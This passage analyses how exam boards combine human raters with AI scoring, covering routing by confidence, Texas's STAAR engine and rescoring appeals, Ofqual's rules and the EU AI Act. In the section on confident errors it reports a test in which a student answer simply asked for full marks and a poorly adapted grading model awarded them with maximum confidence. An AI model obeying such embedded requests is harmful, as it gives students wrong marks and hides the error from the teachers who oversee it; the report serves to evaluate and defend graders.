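| Sampling | The exam board has to prove that the AI is valid, reliable and unbiased, and experts don't agree on how much evidence is enough. If checkers find a bad mark and can't explain it, the board may have to re-mark everything. |
| Full review | The board saves no time, and the AI's mark may sway the reviewer. The results would be very useful for research. |
| Parallel scoring | The AI's mark can't sway the rater, and large gaps help the board monitor its markers. Someone has to judge between the two marks when they conflict. |
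| Routing | The board marks students' work in different ways, which may be unfair. It has to keep checking that the right responses go to people. |
| Division by criterion | The board has to make sure that the rater and the AI don't both give credit for the same thing. |

The next table compares the accuracy of several arrangements, using the same rater, whose typical error is three marks, and the same AI, whose typical error is two. The comparison assumes that their errors are unbiased and unrelated and follow a bell curve. For routing, it also assumes that the AI's typical error is four marks on the hardest fifth of the scripts and one mark on the rest, while the rater's is the same on all scripts.

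| Arrangement | Scripts a person reads | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | All | 3.0 |
| AI alone | None | 2.0 |
| AI as a check: the rater's mark stands unless the AI's differs by more than six, when a second rater's mark replaces it | All, and 10% twice | 2.6 |
| Parallel scoring, equal average | All | 1.8 |
| Parallel scoring, best weights | All | 1.7 |
| Routing a random fifth to the rater | 20% | 2.2 |
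| Routing the hardest fifth to the rater | 20% | 1.6 |

Using the AI only to check the raters improves their marks the least, because the AI affects just one script in ten. But those scripts account for about a third of the raters' total squared error, so they are the ones that most need a second reading. This arrangement may suit a board that wants every final mark to come from a person.

Parallel scoring is more accurate because it uses both the human and the AI mark for every script. Having a second rater read the 10% of scripts where the two marks differ widely, then averaging all three marks, would reduce the typical error only from 1.80 to 1.76. When the marks differ by seven, the rater and the AI have often erred in opposite directions, so their average is reasonable. The extra reading helps more with blunders that a bell curve underestimates, such as a missed page or a technical fault.

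Large gaps between the two marks are a useful warning only if the errors in those marks are independent. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, only about 2% of scripts would have a gap of more than six marks, compared with 10% if they were unrelated. The board would see fewer disagreements even though the averages would be less accurate.

Anchoring hides even more disagreement. If the rater sees the AI's mark first and moves halfway towards it, the rater's new mark equals the average of the two original marks, so it is still fairly accurate. But every gap between the rater and the AI is half as large, and only about one script in 1,000 now has a gap of more than six marks. The board therefore loses most of the warnings that large gaps provide. If it also averages the rater's new mark with the AI's, it counts the AI's mark twice.

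### Routing by confidence

In the example, routing is the most accurate arrangement when people get the right scripts and worse than the AI alone when they get a random selection. The result depends on knowing which scores to doubt, so many programmes use a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the AI's score is to be right. There are three common ways to get one:

- Ask the model how confident it is.
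- Have the model score the response several times and see how much the scores vary.
- Use the probabilities that the model calculates as it generates the score.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared these methods for seven models on three sets of short answers. The models' stated confidence best predicted whether a score was right. But the confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, so a threshold of 50% might accept almost every score. A programme should base its threshold on how its own model's confidence scores are distributed.

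*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes the usual approach. Developers use answers that people have already scored to measure how often the AI is wrong at each level of confidence. They then choose a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted scores below a limit. Suppose the limit is 5%. If 700 of 1,000 test answers are above a threshold of 0.90 and the AI scores 28 of them wrongly, the error rate is 4%, so the threshold is acceptable. If lowering it to 0.80 would accept another 100 answers, 20 of them scored wrongly, the error rate would rise to 6%, which is over the limit.

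A strict limit on scoring errors can leave people with most of the work. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, even the best results allowed only about 11% to 20% of answers to be scored automatically if no more than 5% of the accepted scores could be wrong. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) automatically scored 35% to 65% of short answers while keeping quadratic weighted kappa at 0.80 or higher. The two standards aren't equivalent, because kappa gives little weight to many small errors that the 5% limit counts in full. Kappa was 0.347 higher for the answers *CHiL(L)Grader* accepted than for those it rejected, so its confidence scores did separate easy answers from hard ones.

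The number of serious errors that routing catches is a better test of it than average agreement. *CHiLLER* (2026) describes a system that sent 29 of 180 answers to a teacher. Those 29 included nine of the AI's 12 large errors, compared with about two expected in a random 29. The other three were among the 151 answers that the system accepted. With only 12 large errors, the true catch rate could be much higher or lower than 75%. How well the confidence scores matched reality also depended heavily on the course.

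### Confident errors

Routing can't catch an error that the AI makes with high confidence. *CHiLLER* tested an answer that simply asked for full marks, and a model that hadn't been adapted enough to the task gave it full marks with maximum confidence. A student who found such a trick would get the wrong score, and the answer wouldn't go to a teacher who might have noticed.

Scoring the same work repeatedly doesn't solve this. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) looks back at an earlier AI system that scored 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams at ETH Zurich. Software transcribed each exam, and a language model scored it ten times. The system accepted an exam's scores if they varied little across the ten runs and the total wasn't close to zero, which left 40 exams for people. But when the transcription contained an error, all ten runs could produce the same wrong score.

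A newer system built on GPT-6 Astra reads the original pages, so it avoids errors from a separate transcription step. Kortemeyer found that agreement with human scores had improved substantially, especially for diagrams. The program checks that the AI has scored every criterion and given only permitted marks, but these checks don't show whether the AI has judged the physics correctly.

Some programmes also use the AI's score to decide which answers people should check. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025), people check any answer that the AI scores below a set level, because earlier research found that AI graders reject correct work more often than they accept incorrect work. This protects students from losing marks they deserve. It also means that people correct more of the AI's harsh errors than its generous ones, so marks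 will tend to be slightly too high overall.

A programme can estimate how often the AI makes confident errors by having people score a random sample of the responses it would have accepted. If they find no serious errors in 300 responses, the true rate is probably below 1%. In an exam with 100,000 accepted responses, that could still mean hundreds of serious errors.

### Whether routing is fair

Routing some essays to human raters can improve overall accuracy and still treat students unequally. Suppose human raters are one mark harsher than the AI on average. A student whose essay goes to a human rater then loses an average of one mark compared with an equally good student whose essay doesn't. If 30% of second-language writers and 10% of other students go to human raters, routing alone lowers second-language writers' scores by an average of 0.3 marks and other students' scores by 0.1.

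The programme can reduce this problem by having both people and the AI score a random sample of essays, then adjusting for the average difference between their scores. But the difference may not be the same for essays routed to human raters because they are unusual. The programme would also need to compare how often essays from different groups of students go to human raters.

Students may not accept different treatment even if the scores are fair. Williamson says a board would need to explain routing carefully. The board could tell students that each answer gets the marking method most likely to be accurate for it, but only if it has tested its human raters on the routed answers. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study* found that the agency's engine did poorly on low-confidence answers, which the agency saw as a sign that routing was working. To show that routing improves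 accuracy, a programme also has to show that human raters score those answers more accurately than the engine. In the example above, if the rater's typical error on the hardest fifth were also four marks, routing those answers to the rater would not improve accuracy.

A programme can also combine the AI's score for a routed response with the rater's. In the example, averaging the two scores for the hardest fifth of responses would reduce the overall typical error from 1.6 to 1.4.

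### What experiments on other tasks found

Combining people and AI has had less encouraging results in other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

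Combining human and AI judgments beat either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

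The averaging formula shows that a weaker rater can improve a better AI's scores, but it assumes that the rater judges independently, makes different errors from the AI and is given a sensible weight in the final score. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People decided case by case how much to trust the AI, and often chose badly. The results are therefore a reason for caution about full review, but provide little evidence about parallel scoring.

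The same researchers have since used AI agents to collect and analyse newer studies, all involving generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) again found that people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments hadn't tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That might favour dividing an essay's criteria between them, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

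Adding AI can also make skilled people worse at finding mistakes. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams had seven hours to reproduce results from published social science papers and look for errors in the code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work with little human input.

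| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in minor errors wasn't statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people using AI may have left some of the responsibility to it, but they didn't test this. The teams used ChatGPT models from 2024, so the AI-led results are weak evidence of what current AI can do. The comparison between AI-assisted and human-only teams is more relevant to exam boards, because it shows that people using an AI tool can succeed about as often as those without it while missing more major errors.

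### Reviewing scripts where the result could change

Raters' time is most valuable where a different score would change a student's result. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the AI has a typical error of two marks. If students' true scores are evenly spread around the pass mark, a script the AI scores at 49 has about a 31% chance of deserving a pass, while one it scores at 44 has about a one in 700 chance. Making the second score one mark more accurate would almost certainly not affect whether the student passed.

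If 1,000 students took the exam, with about 20 at each mark near the boundary, the AI alone would give about 32 students the wrong result. That number would fall to about 27 if a rater with a typical error of three marks independently scored the 160 or so scripts within four marks of the boundary, and the board combined the two marks using the best weights. Having the rater score all 1,000 scripts would bring almost no further improvement. But if the rater's mark replaced the AI's on those 160 scripts, about 39 students would get the wrong result, because the rater is less accurate than the AI.

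The board should review scripts on both sides of the boundary. If it rereads only the narrow fails, it will find students who deserved to pass but miss those who passed and shouldn't have. When several papers count towards a grade, it should also check how close each student's total is to a boundary, because a script in the middle of a grade on one paper can still decide the overall result.

Reviewing only borderline scripts would miss a good essay that the AI wrongly scores zero. The board therefore also needs to send people any response that the AI scores with low confidence or that has unusual features, along with a random sample of the rest. In the example, reading another 100 scripts for these checks would bring the total to about 260, roughly a quarter of the work of parallel scoring for every student.

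## Texas: what rescoring by people showed about an automated system

Texas has used routing on a large scale since December 2023, when an automated engine began scoring most written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Students take these tests from third grade into high school, where earning a minimum score is a common way to meet a graduation requirement. The state also uses the results to grade schools and districts from A to F. If a school gets five failing grades in a row, the state must close it or put an appointed board in charge.

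A 2023 redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written answers. There were about 15.8 million in 2024, and the law allows 21 days to score them, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a lawsuit over the results. The Texas Tribune reported that the Texas Education Agency expected the engine to save $15 million to $20 million a year, or roughly $1.30 to $1.70 for each answer that no person scores. The agency planned to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000.

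It later gave The Austin Chronicle different figures: net savings of about $9.8 million from 2023 to 2024, and almost 10,000 fewer scorers, down from about 15,000. The higher savings figure is an estimate of what it would cost to have people score every answer on the new tests, so it may differ from the actual change in spending. The two counts of scorers are harder to reconcile.

### How answers reach a person

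The engine, built by Cambium Assessment, is feature-based. It measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and aspects of meaning, and learns from about 3,000 answers that people have scored. The agency stresses that it is not a chatbot and doesn't learn from one answer to the next. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study of the reading and writing tests, describes how the system sorts answers:

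1. Some get an automatic zero, and no person sees them. These include essays of eight words or fewer and essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the reading passage or the question.
2. About 10% go to people at random, as a check on the engine.
3. Unusual answers go to expert raters. Some contain many words the engine doesn't know, and others get a surprisingly high score for their length.
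4. Answers in the lowest tenth for confidence also go to people.

Raters don't see the engine's score, and their score is final. In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of 9.7 million answers, and the rest got only an automated score. The agency retrained the engine on that spring's answers and sent people any answer that either version scored with low confidence, so these answers made up about 16% of the total instead of 10%.

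Some of this human work added little. When the engine flagged an answer for unfamiliar words, expert raters gave it zero at least 97% of the time. The agency is considering whether to stop sending those answers to human raters.

### What the 2024 study found

For short answers, the agency required the engine's scores to match human scores almost as closely as two human raters' scores match each other. Exact agreement could be at most 5.25 percentage points lower, and quadratic weighted kappa at most 0.10 lower. The engine's average score also had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The table shows the average results for the 16 short-answer questions.

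| Short answers | Two raters: exact agreement | Engine and people: exact agreement | Two raters: kappa | Engine and people: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Every question met the criteria on the random sample. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because it had trained on up to a quarter of the short answers in that sample. Results were similar on answers the engine hadn't trained on, although one tenth-grade question narrowly failed. But two raters had agreed on most of those, so the answers were probably easier to score than typical ones.

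The engine's essay scores are harder to assess because two people score each essay. Each rater gives 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar, and the student's score is the sum, out of 10. If the raters are more than a point apart on either part, an expert's score counts double instead. The study doesn't compare one pair of raters with another, so the engine only had to reach a kappa of 0.70 with the summed human scores and stay within the same limit on average scores.

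The Spearman-Brown formula can fill that gap. Two individual raters had a kappa of 0.73 to 0.84 for ideas, depending on the grade, which implies a kappa of about 0.84 to 0.91 between two separate pairs. The engine's kappa with the human pairs was 0.86 to 0.92, so it agreed with them about as well as a second pair would have. The true figure for a second pair may be a little higher because experts settle the widest disagreements.

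People probably scored the low-confidence short answers more accurately than the engine, because two raters agreed with each other more often than the engine agreed with people. Their advantage seems to have been much smaller on low-confidence essays, where the average kappa was 0.47 between two raters and 0.45 and 0.49 between a rater and each of the engine's two component models. Replacing the engine's score with a single rater's would have added little accuracy on those essays, but Texas uses two raters.

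### The rise in zeros

When the engine was first used in December 2023, more written answers across the state received zeros. Lewisville's school superintendent reported a "drastic increase" and said she couldn't tell whether the engine or the question was responsible.

The agency told The Texas Tribune that the engine wasn't to blame. In December 2022, only a blank answer could receive zero, but under the new rubric an answer that lacks coherent structure or evidence can too. The agency also pointed out that most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score.

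The rubric change is a plausible reason for the increase in zeros from the previous December. Retakers can help explain why December scores were worse than spring scores, but they don't explain that increase, because they usually make up most of the December group. They also don't explain Lewisville's zeros, because its students take the test for the first time in December.

The Texas Education Agency could have tested its explanation by having people score a random sample of the December essays without seeing the engine's scores. In *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses*, it offered districts an appointment to look at the essays that got zero but said it would not discuss the scoring.

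Results from the following spring count against the view that the engine gives too many zeros. The table shows how often essays in the random sample received a zero for ideas.

| Grade | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros from people | 27% | 24% | 47% | 33% | 21% | 22% | 32% | 23% |
| Zeros from the engine | 26% | 18% | 38% | 27% | 20% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

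People gave more zeros than the engine in every grade. But these figures exclude the automatic zeros given that spring to about 10% of all essays (some 320,000) and nearly 16% of third-grade essays. Most of those essays were probably too short or too heavily copied to earn any points. Still, an otherwise reasonable essay that quoted too much of the passage would get a zero without anyone reading it. The agency had also retrained the engine on spring answers, so the results can't show what happened in December.

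### What happened when districts asked for rescoring

A parent or district can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. The table combines figures from Menchaca and The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The statewide figures are for reading tests.

| Where and when | Sent for rescoring | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, spring 2024 | 2,758 | Not given |
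| Texas, 2025 (as of July) | About 21,600 | Nearly 6,200 (28%) |
| Texas, spring 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 (21%) |
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, third grade only, 2025 | About 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | About 37% |

Dallas's total for 2024 is higher than the state's, so the two must be counting different things.

By July, rescoring had raised the scores of only about 0.2% of the more than 3 million reading tests Texas students took in the 2024–25 school year, a share the agency emphasises is small. Neither this figure nor the 28% is an error rate for the whole system, because most tests were not rescored and districts chose which ones to send.

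A few points can matter a lot to a student. At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised 22 of 59 scores, seven of them from failing to passing. Some of those students no longer had to take remedial English. In Arlington, 38 schools got higher accountability scores after rescoring, and some moved from an F to a D.

Rescoring costs $50, but only if the score stays the same. If every unsuccessful request in 2025 incurred the fee, Dallas paid about $176,000. The principal of that high school doubted that many of its mostly low-income parents would risk $50. Students with equally doubtful scores may therefore get different results depending on whether their district will pay.

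### The court's view of a changed score

Five districts sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing that year's school ratings, and another 28 joined them. They argued, among other things, that the engine was unreliable, citing unexpected results and their success with rescoring. A trial court blocked the ratings, but on July 3, 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the districts' claims against the state's education commissioner.

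Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote in the court's opinion that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The state had called testing specialists who defended the engine, while the districts had relied on school administrators. The court held that only expert evidence could show that the scoring was unreliable, and that the districts had offered none. The court didn't measure the engine's accuracy. A partial dissent agreed that the state could publish the ratings but would have let the districts seek more evidence.

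Brister was right that a second score can't show which of the two is closer to the true score, though the average of many independent scores could. The districts' rescoring couldn't provide such an average, because each appeal added only one new result and the agency doesn't let scores go down.

### Why appeals raise scores even when the engine is fair

Suppose 1,000 essays all deserve a 4. An engine with no bias gives 250 of them a 3, 500 a 4 and 250 a 5. A person whose errors are the same size, and equally often too high or too low, then rescores them under a rule that scores can rise but not fall.

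| Engine's score | Essays | Essays whose score rises |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 188 (75%) |
| 4 | 500 | 125 (25%) |
| 5 | 250 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 313 (31%) |

Nearly a third of the scores rise even if the district sends in every essay. Another 313 would fall if the rules allowed it. If the district sends in only the essays that look underscored, 75% rise, although the person rescoring them is no more accurate than the engine. This is regression to the mean. The lowest scores include most of the essays that the engine scored too low by chance, and a second score is unlikely to be too low in the same way.

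The 2024 study gives a rough idea of how much this matters in Texas. In its random sample, people and the engine gave different scores for ideas to between 41% and 51% of essays, depending on the grade. Their average scores were similar, so people gave the higher score to about one essay in five. If rescorers work the same way, about a fifth of engine-scored essays chosen at random would gain at least a point for ideas. The statewide success rates for rescoring requests, 28% and 21%, are not far above that, but the comparison is rough because requests can also cover short answers, on which people and the engine disagree less often.

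An agency official pointed out to Alpine's superintendent that the fee gives districts a reason to choose tests whose scores are likely to go up. The success rate fell as requests tripled between 2025 and 2026, as you would expect if districts began sending in less obvious cases. Dallas's superintendent said she considered two bad years a pattern, though one might be an outlier, but a fair engine would produce the same pattern every year if the district kept choosing low scores to challenge.

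People had also given 42% of the scores that were raised in 2026, though they score only about a quarter of the answers. That doesn't prove they were less accurate than the engine, since they get the hardest answers, and Menchaca doesn't report how many rescoring requests involved each kind of score. If three-quarters of the requests were for engine scores, about 16% of those scores rose, compared with 35% of the human ones. If half were, about 24% of the engine scores rose, compared with 17% of the human ones.

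The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of rescored third-grade tests, and nearly 40% of those from Dallas gained at least four points out of 10. The rubric could be one reason for such large gains, because an essay that gets zero for ideas must also get zero for conventions. If two raters each give that essay one point for ideas and one for conventions, its total goes from 0 to 4. Third-graders often write very little, and many of their essays may be close to the boundary between zero and one for ideas. Some of the original scores might also have been automatic zeros. Selection could still explain why so many scores rose, but the agency ought to check for a fault in the engine or its rules.

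### What a blind random sample can show

A better test would have two people independently score a random sample of essays without seeing the engine's scores, and would count scores that were lower than the engine's as well as those that were higher. If people gave higher scores on average, the engine would be too harsh by their standards. If the averages matched and the engine differed from each person about as much as the two people differed from each other, the successful appeals would mostly reflect the usual variation between scorers.

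Texas already has most of what it needs for this test. In its random check, two people score every essay without seeing the engine's scores. In 2024, the engine's average for ideas was slightly higher than people's in seven of eight grades, by no more than 0.12 points out of six. For conventions, its average was higher in four grades and lower in the other four, and the largest gap was 0.15 points out of four. These averages show no sign that the engine was harsh in general.

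Educators in Brownsville, a mostly Hispanic district, worried that the engine would limit how students could express themselves. In the random sample, the engine gave students still learning English slightly higher average scores than people did. This is reassuring about average scores, but the engine, people or both could still score a particularly original essay too low.

The same check on the 2025 third-grade essays could show whether the engine scored too harshly that year. A sample of nearly 30,000 essays, as in 2024, would reveal even a bias of a few hundredths of a point. The agency should add a random sample of automatic zeros, which its routine comparison leaves out. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership, told The Austin Chronicle that he worries most about monitoring over time, because "People stop checking."

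The agency defended the engine in its reply to Alpine by attributing changed scores to the "inherent variability in evaluating writing". Alpine's superintendent accepted that point but objected that the A–F school ratings treat the same scores as exact. A more accurate engine would reduce this problem, but human scores vary too.

### Automatic rescoring near a boundary

In December 2025, Texas began automatically rescoring essays by students who were one point short of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, does not require this until the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency chose to start early, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Districts receive a report with the original and new scores and can still request other rescores.

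This helps students whose families or districts wouldn't have risked the fee, but it rescores only students just below a level, not those just above. Suppose 1,000 students are one point short of a level and another 1,000 have just reached it. If rescoring would raise a fifth of the first group's essay scores and lower a fifth of the second group's, rescoring only the first group moves 200 students up and none down. More students will reach each level even if nobody writes any better. Anyone comparing results from before and after the change should allow for this.

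A student whose essay wrongly gets a 0 instead of a 4 may end up too far below the next level to get an automatic rescore. The agency could catch some of these errors by having people read essays that scored 0 when the student did well on the rest of the test.

### The 2026 rating changes

In September 2026, the state raised the ratings of several schools and districts after people rescored student answers. This was separate from the appeals, as Menchaca (2026) explains in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*. The answers were "text entry" responses, in which a student types a number, word or phrase. The agency says its scoring engine hadn't graded any of them, so the changes are not evidence that the engine scored essays badly.

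In this yearly review, content experts look for answers that deserve credit but don't fit the original scoring rules. For example, they might accept "ferst" where the correct answer is "first". According to The Texas Tribune, about 27,200 students gained credit, or 1.7% of the 1.6 million exams reviewed, and no scores went down. Requests raised about half that many reading scores that year. When experts accept a misspelling, every student who typed it can get the credit, including those whose districts would never have appealed.

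## What laws and exam regulators require

Texas lets a scoring engine set most marks and has people rescore answers on request. An English exam board that did the same with a language model would break the rules of Ofqual, the exam regulator. European Union law lets schools use AI scoring as long as someone can oversee it. Ofqual's rules and the EU law both require a person, but neither requires an exam board to show that the person improves the marks.

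### Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations, the exam boards and similar bodies that issue some 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it told all of them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its rules. Ofqual (2024) gives two reasons in its policy on AI.

The rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual's *Section J* defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, guidance from one awarding organisation, says this also applies when a student's own college does the marking.

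Ofqual's other reason is caution. It thinks that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair, and says it would need more evidence before accepting AI as a sole marker. This puts the burden of proof on AI, as IELTS does. Evidence could address these concerns, but however well an AI marked, it still wouldn't be a person, so Ofqual would also have to change its rules or its reading of them to let it mark alone.

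The ban doesn't cover software that only applies marking rules set by human experts, because Ofqual defines AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous". A program that gives one mark for "oxygen", for example, is not AI under this definition. A feature-based engine like the one in Texas is harder to classify, because people choose its features but it learns from scored answers how much weight to give each one.

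Ofqual also regulates the people who mark. For Technical Qualifications, its *Marking and moderation (Conditions TQ9 to TQ10)* requires assessors to be competent, to have no personal interest in the result and to receive training before they start. The awarding organisation must also monitor how they apply the criteria. These requirements are sensible for marking scripts from scratch, but an examiner could meet all of them and still be poor at spotting an AI's mistakes.

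### How much human involvement is enough

In her January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability a "key regulatory question" but does not answer it. An exam board could have people mark every script a second time, mark only some of them, or just monitor the statistics. She cites researchers who want a person to verify automated scores even though this would remove much of the time saved, and others who ask what the minimum human involvement should be.

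The answer could affect which ways of using AI are allowed. Suppose an AI marks 100,000 scripts. Under full review, an examiner approves every mark, perhaps after only a few seconds. Under routing, examiners carefully mark the 20,000 hardest scripts and the AI alone decides the other 80,000 marks. Ofqual bars AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark, so a literal reading might allow even a very quick full review but forbid routing, even if routing gave more accurate results.

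Ofqual also requires markers to take account of all the evidence in a student's answer that the rules allow, which may be a problem for AI even when a person is involved. Williamson points out that a board can feed a whole script into a language model without knowing whether the model used all of it, since the mark might depend only on the first half. A board could test this by changing the second half of some scripts and checking whether the marks change. It could run the same test on human reviewers, who may also stop reading once the AI's mark looks about right.

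Williamson's working paper comes closer than the 2024 policy to calling for evidence about reviewers. She says boards should monitor how well people and AI work together, and that the effectiveness of human checking needs ongoing monitoring. She also adapts guidance from the ITC/ATP committee, under which a board would compare the quality of marking with and without AI to decide whether to use it.

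With only that comparison, the board could still miss that human review was making the marking less accurate. Suppose examiners working alone give the right mark to 80% of scripts, the AI alone to 90%, and the AI with human review to 88%. The board would see an improvement from 80% to 88% and might credit the combination, although review had lowered the AI's accuracy by two percentage points. To detect this, the board also needs the figure for the AI alone.

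In a paper that sets out a working position and doesn't change the rules, Williamson welcomes the use of AI to check examiners' marks and help train examiners. Williamson also accepts that there are principled arguments for using AI marks in important exams, given the right conditions and safeguards, but finds that the evidence doesn't yet support this in general. An exam board would need evidence for its own qualification, covering its students and types of question. Williamson expects this to be more worthwhile for tests that set the same kind of task repeatedly, such as English-language tests, than for exams with new questions every year.

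### The July 2026 revision

Ofqual revised its policy on 16 July 2026, but said in its announcement that "our regulatory approach remains the same". BATOD, a British association for teachers of deaf children, republished the announcement in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The policy's purpose has broadened, though. In 2024, Ofqual introduced it by describing new opportunities to support assessment and new risks to coursework. The 2026 introduction adds that responsible use of AI can improve efficiency and productivity and promote growth. The business secretary has also joined the ministers for education and technology in requesting the document. Ofqual says in its *Regulatory efficiency report 2026* (2026), published a week earlier, that it has asked awarding organisations whether its rules hold back innovative uses of AI.

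Companies and professional bodies in the field welcomed the revision, but they don't seem to think it permits automated marking. RM, which is adding AI marking to its assessment software, says in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* calls human oversight "fundamental" but notes that examiners get tired and drift from the standard. It describes one project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and people reviewed the responses with less confident scores. The association doesn't say how often two examiners agreed on the same responses, or how many errors the reviewers corrected. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the AI marked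 as well as an examiner or whether the human review was useful.

### Academic judgment at universities

Universities in England and Wales award their own degrees, and Ofqual doesn't regulate how they mark. Students can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) after going through the university's own procedures. But under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't rule on any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgment. Courts have similarly said that any opinion of theirs on what mark a student deserves would be "jejune and inappropriate".

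Wonkhe argues that universities could lose some of this protection if AI proposes the marks. The argument runs:

1. The OIA defines academic judgment as a judgment on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A judgment doesn't qualify just because an academic made it.
2. Whether an expert formed an opinion of a particular essay is a question of fact, and the OIA can examine facts and the fairness of procedures.
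3. A lecturer who approves an AI's mark without thinking it through may not have formed an opinion.
4. The university might then be unable to dismiss the student's complaint as a dispute about academic judgment.

This is only an argument so far, since no known ruling has denied a mark this protection because AI proposed it. The closest case Wonkhe gives is a 2025 OIA summary about an MBA student who claimed AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI-detection tool. A marker would find it harder to give such an account if their university had AI propose every mark.

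Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. A lecturer who reads an essay carefully and agrees with the AI has formed an opinion, even if the AI's mark influenced it. The same is true of a second marker who has seen a colleague's mark. The argument is therefore much stronger against hurried approval than against careful review. A university could protect itself by having lecturers write down a provisional judgment before they see the AI's mark, which Jisc recommends for other reasons.

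A student who won on this point wouldn't automatically get a higher mark. The OIA could look into how the university reached the mark and might recommend that someone mark the essay again, but it couldn't decide what mark the essay deserved.

The law on academic judgment protects a lecturer's sincere opinion even when it is badly mistaken, but it might not protect an accurate mark that came only from an AI. This gives universities a reason to have a lecturer actually decide each mark, whether or not that makes marks more accurate.

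### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk because they can affect the course of a person's education and career. It makes an exception for some systems that only check work people have already done. The Act's introductory notes give the example of software that flags grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern. An exam board that used AI to look for odd marks might therefore be exempt from most of the high-risk rules, while one whose AI proposed the marks would have to follow them.

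Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system, such as a school or exam board, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

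None of this requires a person to check every score. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 does require at least two people to separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act has no equivalent rule for exam scores, so a programme that had people check a sample might comply if they could find and correct errors that way.

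The reference to automation bias shows that lawmakers knew about the problem, but making people aware of it may not do much to solve it. When Vicente and Matute warned people about AI errors, the warnings helped in two experiments and made no significant difference in a third. Suppliers must also test their systems and state how accurate they are, but those figures don't measure how well people oversee the AI. A school could know that an engine gives the right score 90% of the time without knowing whether its teachers' corrections raise or lower that figure.

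Under the Act, students have the right to ask for a clear explanation when a school or university bases an important decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The explanation should cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until 2 December 2027 for education and the Act's other listed uses.

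### When a score counts as a decision

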